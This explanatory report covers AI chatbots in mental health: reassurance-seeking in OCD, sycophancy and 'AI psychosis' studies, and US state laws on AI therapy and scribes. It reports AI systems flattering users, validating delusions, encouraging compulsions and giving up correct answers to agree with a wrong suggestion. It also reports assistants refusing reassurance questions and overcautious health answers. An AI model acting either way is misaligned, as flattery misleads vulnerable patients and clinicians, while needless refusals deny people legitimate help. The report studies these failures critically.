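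A better reply would acknowledge Martin's fear, point out that he has already asked several versions of the question, and encourage him to follow his treatment plan. But an assistant may miss the pattern if he starts a new chat every night. Refusing all such questions would also be wrong, because a driver who has good reason to think he hit someone needs to find out.

Online posts suggest that assistants respond inconsistently when people with OCD seek reassurance. In *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of such posts, one person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, and another that an assistant had encouraged compulsions. A third found asking ChatGPT harder to stop than searching Google, because ChatGPT could address the specifics. These posts show what can happen, but people with striking experiences are more likely to write them.

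*Position* (2025), a paper that criticises overcautious health answers, tested three assistants on questions that an anxious person might ask. GPT-5 gave direct reassurance in 52% of its answers and offered help with anxiety in 24%. Gemini gave reassurance in 24% and never offered help with anxiety. The margins of error, nearly 20 percentage points, were too wide to rank the assistants reliably. In a different kind of failure, Gemini did not identify a very unlikely rabies exposure as low-risk, which could have made an anxious person more afraid.

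In the 810 simulated conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the least concerning behaviour with users who had OCD and with users who mainly wanted reassurance. The assistants may handle these users well, or a conversation of at most ten turns may be too short to reveal the harm. Martin's first evening, for example, would look like a success. The simulated users with OCD did get more concerning replies when they tried to become dependent on the assistant or wanted help with something risky.

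Tests may reward the wrong behaviour. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a simulated teacher who has found a lump, already has an appointment, and asks for reassurance, which she says "helps for maybe twelve minutes". GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 for holding back advice, and GPT-5 scored 4.5. GPT-4.1 had responded warmly and repeated comforting statements with her. A therapist treating health anxiety might not do this, though a friend might.

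### Does agreement make people ill?

Researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or feel less lonely. These numbers don't measure how common either outcome is, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, which also stresses that the study does not prove cause and effect.

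*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers only psychosis and draws on a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States from December 2022 to April 2026. Raters judged that 28 patients had "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that begin or worsen during conversations with a chatbot. Seventeen of them were in their first psychotic episode. In 18 cases, the raters judged that the AI had mainly amplified the patient's distorted ideas.

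Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. But more than half of the study period also came after that date, while ChatGPT's audience was growing and clinicians were hearing more about the problem. The study also could not show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it, and technology can feature in a delusion without having contributed to it. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long believed that radio and television were sending them messages. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers back and can develop the patient's idea.

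Case reports can describe one person's story in detail, but there are often several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* has two in its title. Reports from clinicians have similar limits. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes a newspaper survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were mostly negative. One psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated during long conversations with AI. Some of these patients may also be among the 28 in the records study, so the two counts can't simply be added together.

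In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker, alleges that ChatGPT validated his delusion that he had invented a way to travel faster than light, according to *Fatal deception*. Other suits allege that GPT-4o intensified suicidal thinking. Chat logs from such cases can be good evidence of sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence that it caused an illness or a death. A complaint also gives only the plaintiff's side. In May 2026, Aquilina and colleagues listed Irwin's allegations as not yet adjudicated.

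The evidence of benefit also has gaps. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a review that found possible short-term reductions in loneliness, alongside risks such as addiction-like attachment. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, which are built for mental health, may ease depression and anxiety. Those results don't apply to a general assistant without the same structure. Users' own reports are also limited evidence, because Martin would have rated every reassuring answer highly.

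The direction of cause is unclear for dependence on chatbots. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but lonely or anxious people may use chatbots more. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, earlier work by Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue after a chatbot endorsed a delusion. Endorsement may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have both drawn more endorsements and talked for longer.

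Better evidence could come from patients' chat logs, which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare with treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The dates could show whether the chatbot's agreement came before or after the first symptoms. A company could test cause more directly by randomly giving some volunteers a less agreeable assistant for two months and comparing their sleep, social contact and symptoms with those of the other volunteers. It would have to watch closely for harm and exclude people at high risk.

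### When the agreement reaches the clinic

Suppose Denise tells an assistant that she is sure she has bipolar disorder, as her sister does, and mentions a week last spring when she hardly slept and cleaned the whole flat. The assistant agrees that this sounds like hypomania, a milder form of mania, and lists the typical signs. At her next appointment, she tells her psychiatrist about "elevated mood" and "a decreased need for sleep". She is sincere, but she is mixing the assistant's vocabulary with her own memories, and an AI scribe may then record both as her history.

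The way she asked probably made agreement more likely. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes research in which statements drew more sycophancy than questions, and confident first-person statements drew even more. A question such as "What can cause a week of poor sleep and restless energy?" would probably have got a more balanced answer. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that patients sometimes say that they use a chatbot but not what they told it, so her psychiatrist could ask what she typed. The psychiatrist could also have her describe that week again in everyday words, including how many hours she slept and whether she was tired the next day.

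The assistant could still be right, and a patient who has read about hypomania may mention something useful that her psychiatrist never asked about. The danger is that someone will count its agreement as a second opinion, when its only information was Denise's account, including what she already believed.

Clinicians can also lead a model to agree too readily. If a psychiatrist types "This looks like borderline personality disorder, doesn't it?", the model may gather the evidence for that diagnosis and leave out the recent bereavement that explains much of the patient's behaviour. Clinicians know more than patients, so they can spot a bad argument more easily, but a well-argued confirmation may still stop them from looking further.

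Direct tests with psychiatric cases are hard to find. *When the market asks no price* summarises research in which models trained to reason at length made up justifications for users' incorrect suggestions, even though they scored higher on standard benchmarks. It also cites a study that found signs that models had internally represented the correct answer but overrode it to agree with the user. If that happens with clinical questions, a model's score on a medical exam would be a poor guide to how it responds to a psychiatrist with a wrong hunch, because exam questions don't indicate which answer the examiner favours.

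A better test could build on *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which presents the same psychiatric problem to models in the words of a clinician, a relative and a patient. Researchers could add a suggested diagnosis to the clinician's version, correct in some cases and wrong in others. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right without a suggestion, but only 55 when the clinician suggests a wrong diagnosis. It has then abandoned a correct answer in at least 25 cases. The test also needs correct suggestions, because without them a model that ignored every suggestion would pass.

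Until such results exist, a psychiatrist can reduce the risk by leaving her own view out of the question. She might describe what she observed, then ask which diagnoses fit and what would distinguish them. In the research on how people phrase their messages, turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It would also help to leave out Denise's theory at first. If she and Denise each tell their assistants that they suspect bipolar disorder, they may get two confident confirmations based on the same week of poor sleep.

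## Who must consent, who is liable, and what do the rules cover?

Recent US state laws are mostly meant to stop AI from acting as a therapist, while letting clinicians use it for notes, billing and other support tasks. Illinois, Colorado and Maine also require a patient's written consent before AI records or transcribes a therapy session. The clinician remains responsible for what the software writes. Few of these rules apply when a psychiatrist asks a chat assistant for a second opinion or a patient asks one about her medication.

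Five states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Some of these laws also set rules for AI scribes.

### The Illinois law, clause by clause

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may use AI only for two kinds of support.

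Administrative support covers scheduling, billing, insurance claims and general messages that contain no therapeutic advice, such as a model's draft of "Your appointment has moved to Thursday" for Denise's therapist. Supplementary support covers client records, including therapy notes, so writing notes with an AI scribe is supplementary. It also covers finding outside services for a client, and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress if a professional reviews the analysis.

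The therapist needs written consent only when she uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the session. She must first tell the patient in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The patient can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count as consent, and neither does closing a pop-up. If the therapist types what she remembers into a chat assistant and asks it for a note, she does not need this consent because she has not recorded or transcribed the session. She must still protect the patient's confidentiality.

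The law forbids therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They may let it draft treatment plans and recommendations if they review and approve them. The law also bars them from using AI to "detect emotions or mental states", even if they review the results. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The law does not cover physicians, including psychiatrists. If Denise lived in Illinois, this law would require her therapist, but not her psychiatrist, to get written consent to use an AI scribe. General laws on recording conversations would still apply.

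### Five other states

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) covers psychiatrists and trainees. It has a single category, administrative support, which includes "organizing, tracking and managing files or notes" about individual sessions. It has no clause on consent to recording. Clinicians must independently check the accuracy of anything AI produces for billing or session notes, and the licensing board can discipline those who don't. The duty to check does not extend to "managing records", which is listed separately, so a model's summary of a patient's old file might not have to be checked.

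Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers only mental health chatbots. Suppliers must tell users they are talking to AI and may not sell what users type. The law excludes referral tools that only analyse a person's answers to connect the person with a human therapist.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* resembles the Illinois law but fits existing practice more closely. One written consent covers all later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. A therapist may not refuse to treat a patient who declines or withdraws consent. The law expressly lists intake questionnaires, mood scales and sleep tracking as supplementary support, and it does not ban emotion detection.

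Colorado also exempts wellness tools that provide, among other things, "therapeutic session summaries". The tools must not diagnose or treat mental disorders, and must state clearly that they are no substitute for clinical care. Legislators presumably meant apps for patients, but a company that sells an AI scribe could argue that the exemption covers its product because it only summarises sessions. If that argument succeeded, therapists who use the scribe would be free from the consent requirement.

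Maine initially went furthest in requiring therapists to tell patients about their data. As introduced in January, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required them to explain how session data would be stored, retained, used for training and deleted. Legislators amended the bill before the governor signed it on 13 April, according to the Maine Legislature's record. The law firm Orrick describes the enacted version less specifically, as requiring written notice about "data collection and processing". According to BillTrack50's automated summary, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), patients who refuse consent keep their right to services, and clients can sue over harm from AI in therapy. In its *Fiscal Note*, the Maine Legislature anticipates a minimal number of new lawsuits.

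Tennessee's law is less than a page long. According to LexBlog (2026), it forbids companies that develop or deploy AI from advertising it as a qualified mental health professional, and it lets private parties sue.

| State | In force | Clinicians it binds | Category for session notes | Written consent to AI recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | None | – | – |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Therapists and psychiatrists | Administrative | Not required |
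| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapists, but not physicians | Supplementary | Required |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| Maine | July 2026 | Licensed therapy professionals | Supplementary | Required, with notice about data |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy | Supplementary | Required once |

### Is an inferred observation just paperwork?

These laws classify notes by their purpose, which is to keep a record. But as Roth and Ayers argue, a scribe's draft can contain observations and reasoning that nobody voiced. Suppose Denise says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, and the draft reads "anxious, with restricted affect". That entry is part of a note, but it is also a judgement about her state of mind.

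In Nevada and Colorado, a therapist could keep that entry after checking it. In Illinois, the software may have broken the ban on detecting mental states, even if the therapist agrees with the entry. If Denise had said "I've been anxious all week", the model would only have recorded her statement. Many cases are less clear, such as when a patient describes lying awake and worrying and the model writes "anxious". The Illinois law does not define "detect". Under a strict reading, most scribes could not fill in the mental status examination for a therapist there, while under a looser one the ban would apply only to products built to recognise emotions. There seems to be no public ruling on which reading is right.

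Billing tools also fit poorly in the administrative category. An insurance claim needs a diagnosis code, so a model that picks one is in effect proposing a diagnosis. Illinois counts claims processing as administrative support, so the therapist doesn't need the patient's consent to use a model for it. She is still fully responsible, but she might check a suggested code less carefully than a suggested treatment plan because it looks like office work.

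The same uncertainty affects intake chatbots. Illinois defines therapeutic communication to include direct interaction with clients to understand their thoughts and emotions. A chatbot that asks Denise to say more about her low mood might meet that definition, and no therapist could then lawfully use it. In Colorado, the same questions could count as collecting intake information.

The broad categories are easier to enforce than separate rules for each part of the note would be, because a scribe may draft the history, the observations and the diagnosis in one pass. A duty to review the whole note is simpler, but it depends on clinicians catching errors, which they often failed to do in the experiments with faulty drafts.

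### Kaiser, Abridge and consent

Kaiser announced in 2024 that it was introducing Abridge, the scribe from the Wisconsin trial, across its hospitals and medical offices. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that clinicians must ask patients for consent before recording these visits. But several clinicians told the reporters that the consent process does not cover where Kaiser stores recordings, how long it keeps them or who can see them. They could not explain this to patients because Kaiser had not told them.

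Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the therapist on the union's bargaining committee, said managers answered questions about privacy by saying that Kaiser complied with the law. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, said that when a colleague raised concerns, a supervisor told the colleague it was unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

The clinicians also doubt that consent is always freely given. Marcucci-Morris said patients often hear that the scribe reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so refusing can feel unkind. When Pacheco was herself a patient at Kaiser, her doctor did not ask for her consent but told her the software would be used. She refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable. Pacheco later changed doctors. A patient in the middle of treatment for depression might find it harder to object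 or to start again with someone else.

Clinicians may feel pressure as well. Marcucci-Morris represents colleagues under investigation for late notes, and said managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to save time and avoid discipline. She considers this coercive. Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* quotes Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe as saying that use is optional for clinicians and patients. Both accounts could be accurate, because a clinician who is behind on her notes may find it hard to refuse a tool even if company policy makes it optional.

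Kaiser told The Markup that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent" and that it handles the data as federal privacy rules require. The clinicians' objections come mostly from union members in a contract dispute. Neither article has figures on how often patients refuse or feel pressured.

Most of the clinicians in these accounts work in California, where legislators were still considering a bill on AI "therapists" in August, according to KFF Health News' *California Lawmakers Push To Install Guardrails On AI 'Therapists'* (2026). Colorado's rules would have settled only part of the dispute, because they would require written notice that AI will record the session and why, but not of how long the provider keeps the recording. Of the six states, only Maine seems to require therapists to tell patients how their data is handled.

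### What happens to recordings and transcripts

Kaiser told The Markup that it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days. Staupe told Proof News only that Kaiser keeps the documentation for a limited period and then permanently deletes it. It is not clear whether the 14-day limit also covers transcripts, which are easier to search and copy than audio.

Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, called the drafts "pretty darn good" and likes to check the transcript when she finishes her notes at the end of a busy day. But she wants the recording destroyed as soon as the note is complete, because a breach becomes more likely the longer Kaiser keeps it. The American Psychological Association also advises providers to store such data only as long as necessary.

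Deleting recordings quickly can make errors in notes harder to prove. Suppose Denise reads her note online three weeks after the session and finds a suicidal thought she never mentioned. The recording would have been deleted after 14 days, so neither she nor the therapist could use it to show the mistake. A clinic could reduce this problem by inviting patients to read the note within the first week and keeping the recording longer only if they dispute something.

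The clinic's contract with the software company determines what the company may do with the data. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup that contracts differ on whether the company can train AI on recordings, how long it can keep them, and what happens when the contract ends. Patients rarely see these terms. According to Proof News, Abridge's privacy policy lets the company remove identifying details from conversations and then use the conversations to develop products, including machine learning tools. Kaiser says Abridge does not train AI on Kaiser patients' data.

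Denise's husband could recognize her from a transcript even if her name were removed. Proof News also found that a telehealth platform had trained an AI model on de-identified therapy sessions, and that one patient's transcripts were exposed in court. A leaked transcript would reveal far more than a conventional therapy note, which is often only a few sentences long.

### Who answers for the note?

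The clinician who signs a note is responsible for it, no matter who or what drafted it. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for AI's outputs and for the use of patients' data. Colorado makes them responsible for reviewing the outputs, and Nevada treats a failure to check billing material and session notes as unprofessional conduct.

This responsibility includes what the draft left out. Suppose a scribe omits Denise's overdose, her therapist signs the note, and a colleague who relies on it judges her to be at low risk. If Denise then came to harm and sued, a court would probably ask whether a reasonably careful therapist would have recorded the overdose. Blaming the software would be a weak defence, because the therapist heard Denise mention the overdose. Denise would still have to show that the omission contributed to the harm. Nevada's duty to check accuracy may not clearly cover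 this case, since every sentence in the note could be accurate.

The software company may also be liable. Colorado's rules on how companies present AI to the public do not make clinicians liable for defects attributable to the developer or deployer. The developer's or deployer's own liability falls under consumer protection law. A clinic that bought the scribe for its staff might count as the deployer. The therapist still has a duty to review the draft. In Denise's case, the therapist could blame the company for a faulty product, and the company could blame the therapist for a careless review.

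Making the clinician responsible gives her a reason to check the draft, and she is usually the only person who can compare it with the session. But her employer often chooses the software and decides how many patients she sees. Marcucci-Morris told Proof News that if scribes became mandatory, Kaiser might allow less time for documentation and raise caseloads, even though clinicians would still have to look for errors. If a health system did this, its clinicians would be legally responsible for checking drafts without having time to do so.

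### Medical device regulators and professional bodies

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for a clinic's administration from the legal definition. A company whose scribe only drafts notes therefore has a good argument that the scribe does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. The argument is weaker if the scribe suggests diagnoses. Software that makes recommendations to clinicians can also be exempt if the clinicians can independently review the basis for those recommendations, but this exemption does not cover triage software that advises patients directly.

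NHS England issued stricter guidance on scribes in April 2025, advising that software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but that software that uses generative AI to summarise it probably is. Manufacturers can register devices in the lowest risk class based on their own assessment, so registration alone would not mean that anyone had independently counted a scribe's errors.

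In England, the main safeguard for triage tools is that a clinician makes the decision, which is partly why NICE judged two referral chatbots low risk. On 23 November 2026, NICE and the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, opened a programme to work out with developers how to evaluate AI for mental health. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) says some chatbots people use for their mental health may fall under device rules and others may not. The announcement does not mention scribes.

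On 6 May, the Royal College of Psychiatrists announced that it and NHS England would publish more specific guidance on scribes for British clinicians by September, but the guidance does not seem to have appeared. According to RCPsych (2026), it will cover patients with mental health needs or learning disabilities and neurodivergent people, in any care setting. It will address consent, personal accountability and how organisations should buy and evaluate the software. The College accepts that a scribe may sometimes be clinically inappropriate. For example, a scribe might be inappropriate for a man with psychosis who believes his neighbours are recording him. He might agree to it and then say nothing about the neighbours, or he might lack the capacity to decide that day.

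Some guidance for American social workers may be too permissive. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers, lists therapy notes and "research or idea generation" among the administrative uses that Nevada permits. The statute's list is open-ended but mentions neither idea generation nor writing notes. Asking a model for general reading on panic attacks is probably safe, but asking it how to treat a particular patient is harder to call administrative. A licensing board could disagree with a social worker who relied on the guidance to do that.

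### Uses that the rules miss

The new consent clauses do not apply when a therapist describes a patient from memory and asks a chat assistant whether her diagnosis is right, because she has made no recording. Federal privacy law limits which identifying details she can enter, and in some states she must review any treatment recommendation before using it. But these state laws do not require her to tell the patient or note in the record that a model influenced her opinion.

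Record drift is also largely outside the rules. Consent covers the recorded session, and the duty to review mostly concerns one document at a time. A clinician can meet both requirements in March, and a model's summary in June can still change her "unlikely" to "possible". The Illinois, Nevada and Colorado statutes don't require clinics to mark which sentences a model inferred or to measure how often errors survive review. Nevada requires its education department to find a way to examine the accuracy of AI that school counsellors use, but it has no similar requirement for clinics.

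The laws also leave gaps in who and what they cover. The Illinois ban on detecting mental states applies to licensed professionals, so a crisis line staffed by volunteers might still be able to rank texters by suicide risk. The questionnaire in NUHW's complaint about Kaiser would not count as a mental health chatbot in Utah, because it does not hold a conversation. Simulated patients get little attention outside Colorado, which allows them in accredited or approved training programmes. Colorado requires a qualified person to review or control any simulation that involves clinical decisions, but it does not require evidence that the simulated patients behave realistically.

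Denise's late-night questions to a general chat assistant are the hardest use to regulate. Nevada bans AI that companies have "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, but general assistants are not programmed for this. Utah's rules apply only if the supplier presents a chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. Colorado forbids companies to imply that their AI is equivalent to a licensed therapist or that chats with it are as confidential as therapy. The federal health privacy rule generally does not cover what Denise types into an assistant she uses on her own. If the assistant tells her she was right to stop her antidepressant but never claims to be a therapist, it has probably not broken any of these three states' laws.
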